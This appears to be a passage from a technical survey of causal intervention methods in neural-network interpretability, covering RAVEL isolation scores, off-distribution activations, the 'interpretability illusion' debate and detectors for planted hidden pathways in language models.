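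The argument for matching the map to the receiver works quite well for an attention head, because the head computes its queries, keys and values with linear maps after a rescaling step. It gives less guidance for an MLP, which computes nonlinear functions, or for several layers together. It also restricts only how the map *reads* the variable. The lookup table is used to write the new activation, so a useful restriction has to cover φ⁻¹ too. Matching can therefore rule out some implausible maps, but it doesn't yet give a general rule.

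### Several explanations of one network

Even without flexible maps, a perfect score may not identify a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Two algorithms can compute XOR through different steps, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

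The researchers tested every subset of neurons against two candidate algorithms. Each algorithm scored 100% at several places in the network. They also worked in the other direction, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting them. Many parts computed it perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations.

A network may copy a value from one layer to the next, so finding one variable in several places isn't always a contradiction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where a network represents each variable. Finding two algorithms with different steps is a more serious conflict, because they imply different intermediate computations.

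Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network could accept any explanation that lets them do that, but claiming that the network represents a particular variable requires further evidence against the alternatives. Testing more pairs of inputs can't provide this evidence for the XOR network, whose inputs have only four combinations, but larger tasks leave more room for tests in which the alternatives imply different results.

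### Controls to report

A tester should name the family of maps, say how many families they tried, and report three controls. For grammatical number, these could be:

| Control | What to run | Result that weakens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The same architecture with random weights, using the same maps and number of training pairs | Its accuracy is close to the trained network's |
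| Wrong algorithm | A rival that gives the same verbs on ordinary prompts but different ones after a swap, such as the algorithm that checks whether the nouns match | The rival scores about as well |
| Held-out inputs | New nouns, and new kinds of phrase between the subject and the verb | Accuracy falls towards the score for a swap that does nothing |

An untrained network, a wrong algorithm and held-out inputs are all needed as checks because they catch different errors. Testing on an untrained network can expose a map that produces the answers without the network having been trained. This test may miss a map that combines two unrelated directions, such as gender and number, if the network learned those directions in training. Testing with a wrong algorithm is a better check for that error, provided the activations carry the algorithm's variable. Both tests should also use held-out inputs.

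The names experiment on Pythia-410m satisfies two of the three controls. The nonlinear map worked on new names in the trained model and failed on them in the untrained one. The missing control, testing a rival algorithm on the same new names, would show whether the map captures the variable or is just flexible enough to fit any algorithm to a model that can do the task.

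## Checking that only the intended variable changed

A swap can produce the predicted answer and still change more than one variable. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The keys near the cabinet" and swaps in part of an activation from "The child near the cabinet". The model switches from "are" to "is", as predicted if the swapped part carries the subject's number. But that part may also carry whether the subject is a person, which can't be tested with the verb alone because it would be "is" either way. If the model also now gives "who" a higher probability than "which" when it describes the keys, the swap has changed a second variable.

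A carrier that held everything about the subject would pass a separate test for each of the subject's properties, so passing the test for number doesn't show that a carrier holds only number. For this reason, Harding's control condition requires other variables to stay unchanged. In the BERT tests in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, three gradient-based methods had a selectivity of only 0.37 to 0.40 in the last layer, even at their most reliable settings.

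### Why other variables change

Some variables are correlated in the examples used to find the carrier, as ripeness and colour are in Pohl and colleagues' apple example. In the BERT study, the researchers discarded sentences until the two nouns' grammatical numbers were independent, then trained the checking probes on the remaining sentences. They left the correlation in the data for the probes that guided the interventions, because researchers can't always balance real text.

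Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how correlation between concepts affects how well they can be identified. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and topic, and varied how often two values, such as positive sentiment and a scientific topic, occurred together. Linear probes identified the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, then got worse. If two concepts always occur together, no method can separate them without further assumptions, though in theory a few examples where they occur apart can be enough.

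Even uncorrelated variables can also interfere if the network stores them in overlapping directions. Suppose later layers read number along (1, 0) and personhood along (0.6, 0.8), where a reading of 5 means "plural" or "person" and −5 means "singular" or "object". The base has the subject "children", so its activation is (5, 2.5). The source has the subject "key", so its activation is (−5, −2.5).

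| Direction swapped | New activation | Number reading | Personhood reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 2.5) | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | (−5, 2.5) | −5 | −1 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (1, 5.5) | 1 | 5 |

Swapping along the number direction changes the reading for "the children" from plural to singular, but also from person to object. Swapping along a direction at right angles to the personhood direction preserves personhood but leaves the subject weakly plural. A direction in between can give both readings the correct sign, but no single direction gives readings of −5 and 5.

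If the swapped subspace is too large, the swap can also change other variables. The usual training objective for distributed alignment search (DAS) doesn't penalise the extra dimensions, because it rewards only the predicted change in the answer. In the extreme case, the subspace is the whole vector, and the swap replaces every variable the vector carries.

Finally, one variable may depend on another. A city's country determines its continent, so if a network works out the continent from the country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia. A test that requires the continent to stay the same would wrongly count this as an error. Changing each variable in turn helps to identify such cases. If the continent depends on the country, changing the continent should not affect the country, and changing the country should affect the continent only if the change is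 made before the network computes the continent. If the same activations carry both variables, swapping them to change either one should change both.

Side effects can occur even when the features look separate. Mueller and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Most features predicted only one concept, yet steering with a concept's best feature often changed several others. The change in the target concept was on average 0.25 to 0.84 times the summed changes in the others, depending on the model and autoencoder. Steering with two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features can't explain the side effects. The researchers steered at five times a feature's maximum activation, and weaker steering might have had fewer side effects.

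### The RAVEL benchmark

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark to score isolation directly. It has five types of entity, each with several attributes that a language model can state:

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| City | Country, continent, language, time zone, latitude, longitude | 3,552 |
| Nobel laureate | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 928 |
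| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form | 986 |
| Physical object | Category, colour, size, texture | 563 |
| Occupation | Duty, industry, workplace, gender bias | 799 |

For each attribute, a method proposes a carrier in the stream vector above the last token of the entity's name. The researcher swaps the carrier's value from one entity to another and calculates three scores:

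- **Cause** is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source entity's value for the target attribute.
- **Iso** is the share of swaps after which the model still gives the base entity's value for another attribute, averaged over all the other attributes.
- **Disentangle** is (Cause + Iso) / 2.

Suppose the target is the continent, the base city is Paris, and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". These are the answers to expect:

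| Prompt | No swap | Continent isolated | Everything swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in the continent of" | Europe | Asia | Asia |
| "People in Paris speak" | French | French | Japanese |

If a swap changes the continent and preserves three of the city's five other attributes, Cause is 1, Iso is 0.6 and Disentangle, their average, is 0.8. A swap that transfers every attribute scores 1 on Cause and 0 on Iso, so its Disentangle score is 0.5. A swap that does nothing scores about 0 on Cause and about 1 on Iso, so its Disentangle score is also about 0.5.

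The original experiments used Llama2-7B, a model from 2023. These are percentages for entities that the methods did not see in training. The middle columns are for a city's country, and the last is the average over all five entity types:

| Method | Cause, country | Iso, country | Disentangle, all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | – | – | 40.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 70.0 | 40.4 | 48.6 |
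| Selected neurons | 70.6 | 44.8 | 52.2 |
| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 56.5 |
| Selected neurons, multi-task | 73.0 | 58.6 | 53.7 |
| Multi-task DAS (MDAS) | 65.6 | 82.7 | 60.1 |

The multi-task methods add a training loss term that penalises changes to the other attributes. When the target attribute was a city's country, this term raised the Iso score of DAS by 53 points and lowered its Cause score by 18. Increasing the size of the carriers from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

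Doing nothing scores about 50%, so an overall score of 60.1% is only about 10 points better than no intervention. For a verb's past tense, MDAS had an Iso of 88.4% but a Cause of 1.2%, so it usually preserved the other attributes but almost never changed the target. These two scores still average 44.8%. Their harmonic mean, which *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* uses for its own scores, would be 2.4%.

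Averaging can also hide failures in Iso. If swapping latitude perfectly preserved four other attributes but always changed longitude, Iso would still be 80%. Researchers should report a score for each pair of variables.

### What newer methods have reached

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second transformer to choose which tokens and subspace to swap, given a description such as "the country of a city". On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS averaged 84.7% on RAVEL, compared with 76.0% for MDAS. For cities, it changed the target attribute as intended more often than MDAS (Cause score, 70.8% vs. 55.8%) and left other attributes unchanged more often (Iso score, 93.9% vs. 77.9%).

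Such a flexible method could also earn a high Iso score without isolating anything. If it can detect which attribute the base prompt asks for, it can swap the target attribute when the prompt asks for it and do nothing otherwise. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding that part of the prompt from the second transformer. For city names of three tokens, the best version usually read the value above the last token of the source city's name but wrote it above the second-to-last token of the base city's name. A version trained to treat the two prompts alike averaged only 76.9%, so much of the improvement depends on reading and writing in different places. This makes it less clear that the method found a single carrier for each attribute.

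Results for sparse autoencoders are mixed. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports scores of about 0.6 for changing the target and 0.65 for preserving other attributes, while *C²R* (2026) only matched its baseline. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for MDAS because, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the version of RAVEL in a common test suite for autoencoders ablates features instead of swapping their values. "Isolation" also means preserving other attributes in *AdaptiveK*, but a combination of both scores in the account of the test suite.

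Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, examined why MDAS fails on a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, where its interchange intervention accuracy on new examples was only 14.3%. They linked two cities if swaps in both directions gave the predicted answers, then looked for densely linked groups. One group contained mostly English-speaking cities and another mostly Spanish-speaking ones, and accuracy within each was about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a carrier with no effect on the network's output would also pass. The carrier mostly failed when the languages differed. MDAS had preserved the other attributes partly by leaving much of the language information out of the carrier.

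### Running the check on the subject's number

For this check, the source has to differ from the base in every variable that the researcher wants to protect. Swapping between "The keys near the cabinet" and "The key near the cabinet" can't reveal whether the carrier also holds personhood, because both subjects are objects. *MIB* makes the general point that the choice of source input largely defines the task. A suitable source here is "Yesterday, the child near the cabinets", which differs from the base in all four of these variables:

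| Variable | Text added after the base prompt | Preference to measure | Expected after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's number | None | "is" or "was" against "are" or "were" | Moves to singular |
| Tense | None | "is" or "are" against "was" or "were" | Unchanged |
| Subject is a person | A comma | "who" against "which" | Unchanged |
| Nearest noun's number | "and the coins inside" | "it" against "them" | Unchanged |

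The researcher makes the swap at the word "cabinet", lets the model read any added text, and records each preference as the log of a probability ratio. Adding the probabilities of "is" and "was" prevents a change of tense from being mistaken for a change of number.

Any large change to an activation may disturb these preferences a little, so the researcher needs a baseline. One option is to swap randomly chosen subspaces with the same number of dimensions as the carrier and rescale each resulting change to the length of the original change, ‖h′ − h‖. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much each preference changes by chance.

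Suppose the real swap moves the subject's number from −3 to 3 on this scale. The preference for "who" moves by 0.2, which is typical of the random swaps, but the preference for "it" moves by 1.5, more than in 99% of them, so the carrier probably also holds some information about the nearest noun. If the base and source normally differ by 4 on that preference, the swap has transferred about 38% of the difference. Even a side effect no larger than those of the random swaps may be large, so the researcher should report its size too.

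A side effect can also fail to show up in the output. Even if the swap altered the copy of the subject's personhood above "cabinet", the model can still get this information from the unchanged vector above "keys" when it processes the added text. Reserved probes, trained on balanced data from the place where the swap is made, can detect the altered copy.

*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) warns that researchers often can't ensure that a change to an activation affects only the chosen property, so it edits the input sentences instead. An edited sentence is also a useful comparison for an activation swap. If replacing "keys" with "key" in the prompt shifts the model's preferred verb form, a similar shift after the swap may be the network's normal response to a singular subject.

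### When two variables can't be separated

In the RAVEL experiments, none of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. Correlation can't fully explain these failures, because latitude and longitude were among the less correlated pairs. Harding notes that two uncorrelated variables can share a carrier, and that two correlated variables can have different carriers.

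The carrier may hold a *blend*, a single value that depends on both variables. Suppose a coordinate holds the sum of number and personhood, where "plural" and "person" each count as 5, and "singular" and "non-person" each count as −5. "Keys" and "child" both give 0, while "children" gives 10 and "key" gives −10. Swapping the coordinate between "keys" and "child" should change nothing, even though the words differ in both variables. Swapping it between "children" and "key" should affect both the verb and the choice of "who" or "which". Two separate variables that shared a subspace would not cancel in this way.

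The content may instead be *indeterminate*: nothing about the network favours one variable over the other. This is plausible if the two variables agree on every input the network handles, or if no later computation responds to a difference between them. The best evidence against it is a set of inputs on which the variables differ and the network's behaviour follows one of them. For example, swapping from Sydney into London should change the country but not the language, and swapping from Toronto into Montreal should change the language but not the country. If the first swap changes the country and the second doesn't change the language, the carrier probably holds country.

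The *method* may also be too coarse. Evidence for this would be that another method, a smaller subspace or a different layer separates the variables on new inputs. Huang and colleagues found that the country carrier's Iso score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 of Llama2-7B to 0.8 at layer 16, so a test at layer 8 alone would have suggested more mixing than the layer 16 result supports. A coarse method is a less likely explanation for latitude and longitude, because HyperDAS also learned very similar subspaces for the two, with a different search procedure and a newer model. But all these methods swap neurons or linear subspaces, so they could miss a nonlinear separation.

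Sometimes a carrier passes many swaps because it holds a different variable that often agrees with the proposed one. *Bucketing the Good Apples* describes a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute "(A and B) or C". A proposed carrier of the final answer passed about 78% of swaps, but it worked mainly on inputs for which "A and B" was false, because it held C, which equals the answer on those inputs.

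## Checking that the network reached its answer by its usual computation

Even if a swap on "The keys near the cabinet" changes only the variable for the subject's number and makes the model prefer "is", the later layers may have reached "is" in a way they never do on a real singular prompt. Swapping part of an activation often creates an *off-distribution activation*, a combination of values that no prompt produces and that the later layers never received in training. If the later layers process it with neurons that stay inactive on real singular prompts, the swap shows that this part of the activation can control the verb, but not that the model normally controls the verb this way.

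### How a swap leaves the ordinary range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swaps of single coordinates almost always create such activations if a researcher tries enough of them. (Satchel Grant also led the earlier study of counting in small networks.) Suppose the ordinary activations fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take a source at c + (r, 0) and a base at c + (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. The swap takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base, which gives c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

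√(r² + r²) = r√2,

or about 41% further out than any ordinary activation.

In general, if no swap between activations in a set can produce an activation outside it, the set must contain every combination of its coordinates' values. Any such combination can be built by starting from an activation in the set with the right first coordinate, then swapping in each remaining coordinate from an activation in the set that has the right value there. Since no swap leaves the set, the resulting combination must belong to it. A convex solid therefore meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

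A swap is safe in this sense if ordinary prompts produce all four combinations of singular and plural for the subject and the nearest noun, and if each noun's coordinate has the same values whether the other noun is singular or plural. The second condition fails, and the swap isn't safe, if the subject's coordinate tends to be larger when the two nouns match in number.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far interventions move a language model's activations from ordinary ones. They tested mean-difference shifts, activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS, a form of distributed alignment search (DAS) that learns how many dimensions to swap. They compared the altered activations with ordinary ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set have to move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was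 larger than the distance between two sets of ordinary activations. They note that the methods' conclusions may still be correct, since the difference may not affect the later layers.

### A direction that works only as a mixture

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a swap can change a network's answer by creating an off-distribution activation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on every prompt, but a positive value would make "are" more likely and a negative value would make "is" more likely. A plural source prompt then has the activation (1, 0), and a singular base prompt has (−1, 0).

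Now swap along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The source's reading along v is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, a difference of √2. The new activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

| Part swapped | New activation | Effect on the verb |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | None, because later layers ignore it |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | None, because both prompts have 0 there |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | None |
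| Diagonal | (0, 1) | Favours "are" |

Swapping along the diagonal reads the grammatical number from the first coordinate and writes it to the second. The swap from singular to plural works equally well and gives (0, −1). A search that rewards only the right answer will therefore find the diagonal, even though the network never uses either coordinate to choose a verb. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate *causally disconnected* and the second *dormant*, and prove that an equal mixture of the two has the largest effect.

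The hidden neurons of an MLP offer plenty of disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but an output of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation can't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a misleading direction in the layer 8 MLP, using the prompts about Mary and John. Their variable was whether the repeated name came first or second, and a successful swap should make the model prefer the wrong name. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. They trained each direction with DAS and tested it on new names and sentence templates:

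| Part swapped | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

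A reduction above 100% means that the average preference reversed. Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but very little of the residual stream direction's effect. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, as expected if the MLP doesn't normally carry the variable.

Alternatively, the MLP might hold two copies of the variable whose effects cancel, and the swap might move only one of them. The diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the two-coordinate example fit this description exactly. Makelov and colleagues think this is less likely, partly because exact cancellation should be rare. They also gave the MLP random weights and added the change in its output to the real MLP's output. DAS then found a direction with an even larger effect on the logit difference. Random weights can't have learned to carry the position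 of a name, so the direction seems to depend on where the MLP is in the network, not on what it has learned.

They therefore predict that almost any MLP between two components that pass a variable through the residual stream will contain a misleading direction. They recommend searching in the stream itself, because every earlier contribution at that token must pass through it.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

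Makelov and colleagues call such a direction an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that a carrier the network uses may also vary along directions that later layers ignore, because earlier layers need not avoid those directions. Removing the part along those directions could therefore weaken a genuine carrier too.

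Wu and colleagues use an example network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. It turns an input x into three hidden units holding (x, 0, x), then multiplies them by the weights 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so the output is x. The third unit seems to carry x. Replacing its value at x = 1 with its value at x = 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues then removed the part of this unit's direction that doesn't affect the output, leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along that vector raised the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the original increase.

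The loss arises because the remaining vector is shorter than 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1. Rescaling removes the loss here, although they say it would increase it. The swap then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the third unit passes the test. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes too. In a network with one output, removing every direction that doesn't affect the output leaves only one, so this network is too small to show whether the test is sound.

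The choice of coordinates is a deeper problem. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden layer of this network can make the "illusory" direction take the third unit's role. They reply that a similar change in a transformer would have to mix the activations of components with different functions, such as MLPs and the residual stream. Their defence is reasonable for a claim about one MLP, but they assume that components are the right units of explanation.

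Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence that such directions arise in practice. They consider the search a failure because the direction it found changes only 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of the prompts right. They add that the reduction in the logit difference can be misleading, because lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a model spreads such signals over several components, so it matters if one component consistently reduces the logit difference by about half. In their factual recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues had trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just copy the source's answer and fail on every other pair.

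Neither side takes the MLP direction as good evidence that this MLP normally carries the name's position. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also got about 4% accuracy in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Requiring high accuracy on new examples would have excluded this case, but it wouldn't exclude a hidden route that had a stronger effect on the answer.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

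Grant and colleagues call any departure from the ordinary activations *divergence* and distinguish two kinds. It is *harmless* to many claims if the later computation ignores it. For example, if the next weight matrix W sends the added vector v to zero, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.

Divergence can also be harmless even along a direction that later layers use. Suppose those layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate, and its size usually rises with another variable. Replacing a 1 with a 5 may then create an unusual combination of size and that other variable without changing the network's behavior.

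Divergence is *pernicious* if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs of the relevant kind but affects the answer after the intervention. Their example, relabelled here for singular and plural subjects, has four input numbers, h₁ to h₄, and three hidden units. Each unit outputs zero if its total is negative, and the network answers "are" if the sum of the units' outputs is positive. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄.

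Plural prompts give (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and singular prompts give (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit outputs 0 for all four. The plural average minus the singular average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first singular activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the third unit outputs 0.5 and the other two output 0. The network now answers "are", but only because of a unit that no real plural prompt activates. Adding the same vector to the second singular activation also produces "are", but through the first unit, which some real plural prompts activate. The same intervention can therefore work in different ways on different prompts.

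A swap can open a hidden route without using any extreme value. In another of their examples, the score is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ and h₂ cancel because they are always equal on ordinary inputs. The base is (1, 1, 1, 1), with a score of 1, and the source is (3, 3, −1, −1), with a score of −1. Swapping only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which also scores −1. The swap matches the source's score only because it breaks the cancellation. The value 3 is ordinary for h₂, but h₂ never differs from h₁ on ordinary inputs.

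An intervention may have effects that do not appear in the tested prompts. Grant and colleagues describe a network in which an intervention seems to work as planned but also lowers the threshold that a context signal must exceed to produce a third answer, from 1 to 0.75. They call this a *dormant behavioural change* and point out that nobody can test every context.

Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. In slides about the paper, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding "a" pathway that does something from finding "the" pathway that does it. Activating a hidden route may still support the claim to have found "a" pathway, but it undermines the claim to have found "the" pathway.

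They also propose a procedure for cases in which anything the later layers ignore counts as harmless:

1. Find the ordinary activations closest to the altered one, among prompts with the intended answer.
2. Fit a flat surface through these neighbours, and take the vector v from the surface to the altered activation.
3. Add v to a varied set of ordinary activations and measure the largest change in the output.

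If the largest change is negligible, the procedure classifies the divergence as harmless, but it can miss a change that appears only in contexts that were not tested.

### Keeping interventions close to ordinary activations

Another approach is to train the intervention to produce ordinary activations in the first place. Suppose the base has a plural subject and a singular nearest noun, and the swap should make the subject singular. Grant and colleagues average the activations from real prompts in which both nouns are singular. This average, h_CL, is the target for the altered activation ĥ. The *counterfactual latent loss* (CL loss) is

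L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL).

The first term penalises the distance between the two vectors, and the second rewards similarity in their direction. Training minimises εL_CL + L_DAS, where L_DAS is the usual loss for wrong answers and ε is the weight on the new loss, L_CL.

With Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Grant and colleagues also applied the CL loss, without L_DAS, to only the two relevant dimensions in a synthetic ten-class task. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%.

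The resulting maps also worked better on groups of classes left out of training. Across 30 trained maps, those with higher divergence tended to be less accurate on new classes (R² = 0.73), though all the maps came from one simple synthetic setting. The loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence. Grant and colleagues say it makes activating hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule it out.

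When a variable has many values, the activations that represent them may lie on a curve, and a straight line between two points on the curve passes through activations that are not on it. On a circle of radius 1, for example, the midpoint between (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is the centre, which no input produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) avoids this by moving activations along a fitted curve or surface. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared moving along a straight line with moving along the curve, for activations that encode means between 300 and 700. The straight line took the model's predictions far from the intended distributions, while the curve kept them much closer. Following a curve suits a graded variable better than one with two values, such as grammatical number, which has no obvious curve to follow.

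### Testing the detectors with planted pathways

None of this shows whether a given success used a hidden pathway, because in a real network nobody knows the right answer in advance. Liu and Chen solved this by building hidden pathways into four language models (Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B). They used prompts like "The keys near the cabinet" and prompts that call for "he" or "she", such as "The king from Paris said that". They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

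Each planted unit reads the input x of an MLP above the last token and computes

a(x) = max(0, u·x − b).

Here u is a fixed direction, and Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on all those prompts, and the model's answers don't change. If an intervention pushes u·x above b, the unit starts to influence the answer. Each configuration has 24 such units and one of four kinds of pathway:

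- **Silent:** new units affect the output directly.
- **Hijack:** the planted units drive one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** they drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** they drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its ordinary range, so only the combination is unusual.

The interventions included whole-vector swaps, mean-difference shifts of various strengths and several forms of DAS. Liu and Chen looked for the wrong-mechanism successes by switching off the planted pathways and checking whether the predicted answer disappeared.

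#### Distance from ordinary activations

Distance from ordinary activations, the obvious warning sign, poorly distinguished wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones in Liu and Chen's tests. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, where chance is 0.5. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest ordinary activation and distance from the flat surface through nearby activations both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. Neither exceeded 0.62 on any task.

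A score below 0.5 means that successes through the wrong mechanism were usually closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can decide the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own computation often needs a larger change. The three-step procedure from Grant and colleagues scored inconsistently, from 0.23 to 0.87.

These results count against relying on the check in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score other models' answers. The check first flags activations more than two standard deviations from the ordinary ones. It then labels the divergence pernicious if the intervention's effect is at least 10% of the original difference in the output. The first step can miss a hidden pathway. The second can't distinguish a hidden pathway from a genuine carrier of the variable, because swapping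 a genuine carrier should also have a large effect.

#### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen's own test, *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* (HPC), examines what happens after the intervention. If the model now answers "is", the researcher takes these steps:

1. Run many ordinary prompts that produce "is", and record the range of each later MLP neuron above the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
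2. Repeat the intervention, but force every neuron that leaves its range back to the nearest limit, one layer at a time.
3. Compare the logit difference before clamping, LD, with the one after it, LD_clamped:

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD on ordinary prompts|.

Suppose the swap gives a logit difference of −4, clamping changes it to −1, and the typical size on ordinary prompts is 3. Dividing the change of 3 by the typical size of 3 gives an HPC of 1, so the unusual neuron values contributed as much preference for "is" as a typical prompt produces. If the divergence has no effect on the later layers' output, the HPC is zero.

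These are the AUROC scores among successful interventions. The "visible" columns give the range over the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, which push single units outside their ordinary range:

| Model and task | Nearest activation, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronoun | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
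| GPT-2, verb | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronoun | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verb | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronoun | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verb | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronoun | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verb | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

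The scores in the third column are high partly because clamping a silent unit to its ordinary range switches it off, which is almost the same operation that Liu and Chen used to label the successes. They treat these pathways as a sanity check. The high scores for verbs in GPT-2 are based on only 14 to 27 wrong-mechanism successes for each visible kind. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, some scores changed by up to 0.21.

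Clamping mostly fails on in-range pathways, which are the real test, because no single neuron leaves its range. In the last column, Liu and Chen first moved each layer's activation onto a flat surface through its 30 nearest ordinary activations, which can remove unusual combinations of neuron values. This helped considerably in both Pythia models and for verbs in Qwen2.5-7B. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, none of their detectors was reliably better than chance, so in-range pathways are still an unsolved problem.

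#### Searches that prefer the hidden route

DAS often found the planted pathways on its own. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible pathways, and these pathways accounted for more than half of the preference in 81–100% of the cases where DAS succeeded. In GPT-2, DAS produced the predicted answer on about 90% of new examples, so high accuracy doesn't rule out this error.

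For verbs, where the model's own signal was stronger, the share was 0.2–7% in GPT-2, 17–26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46–47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

It can help to penalise DAS during training for pushing later MLP activations away from those on ordinary prompts with the same answer. When Liu and Chen did this on the pronoun task in GPT-2, the share of successes that depended mainly on visible pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty failed when they also barred DAS from the directions that carry the model's own signal. DAS succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its successes still depended on the planted pathways.

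### Evidence from unmodified models

Planting pathways tests whether a detector can find them but doesn't measure how often hidden pathways occur, so Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the original models. With whole-vector swaps, mean-difference shifts and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions had an HPC above 1 in any model or task.

They then tried to provoke the problem with *restricted DAS*, which can't use the direction found by ordinary DAS or the directions along which the activations vary most. If the model's signal lies in the excluded directions, any success must come from other directions. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS with one main direction of variation excluded succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of these successes had an HPC above 1, probably because the model's signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

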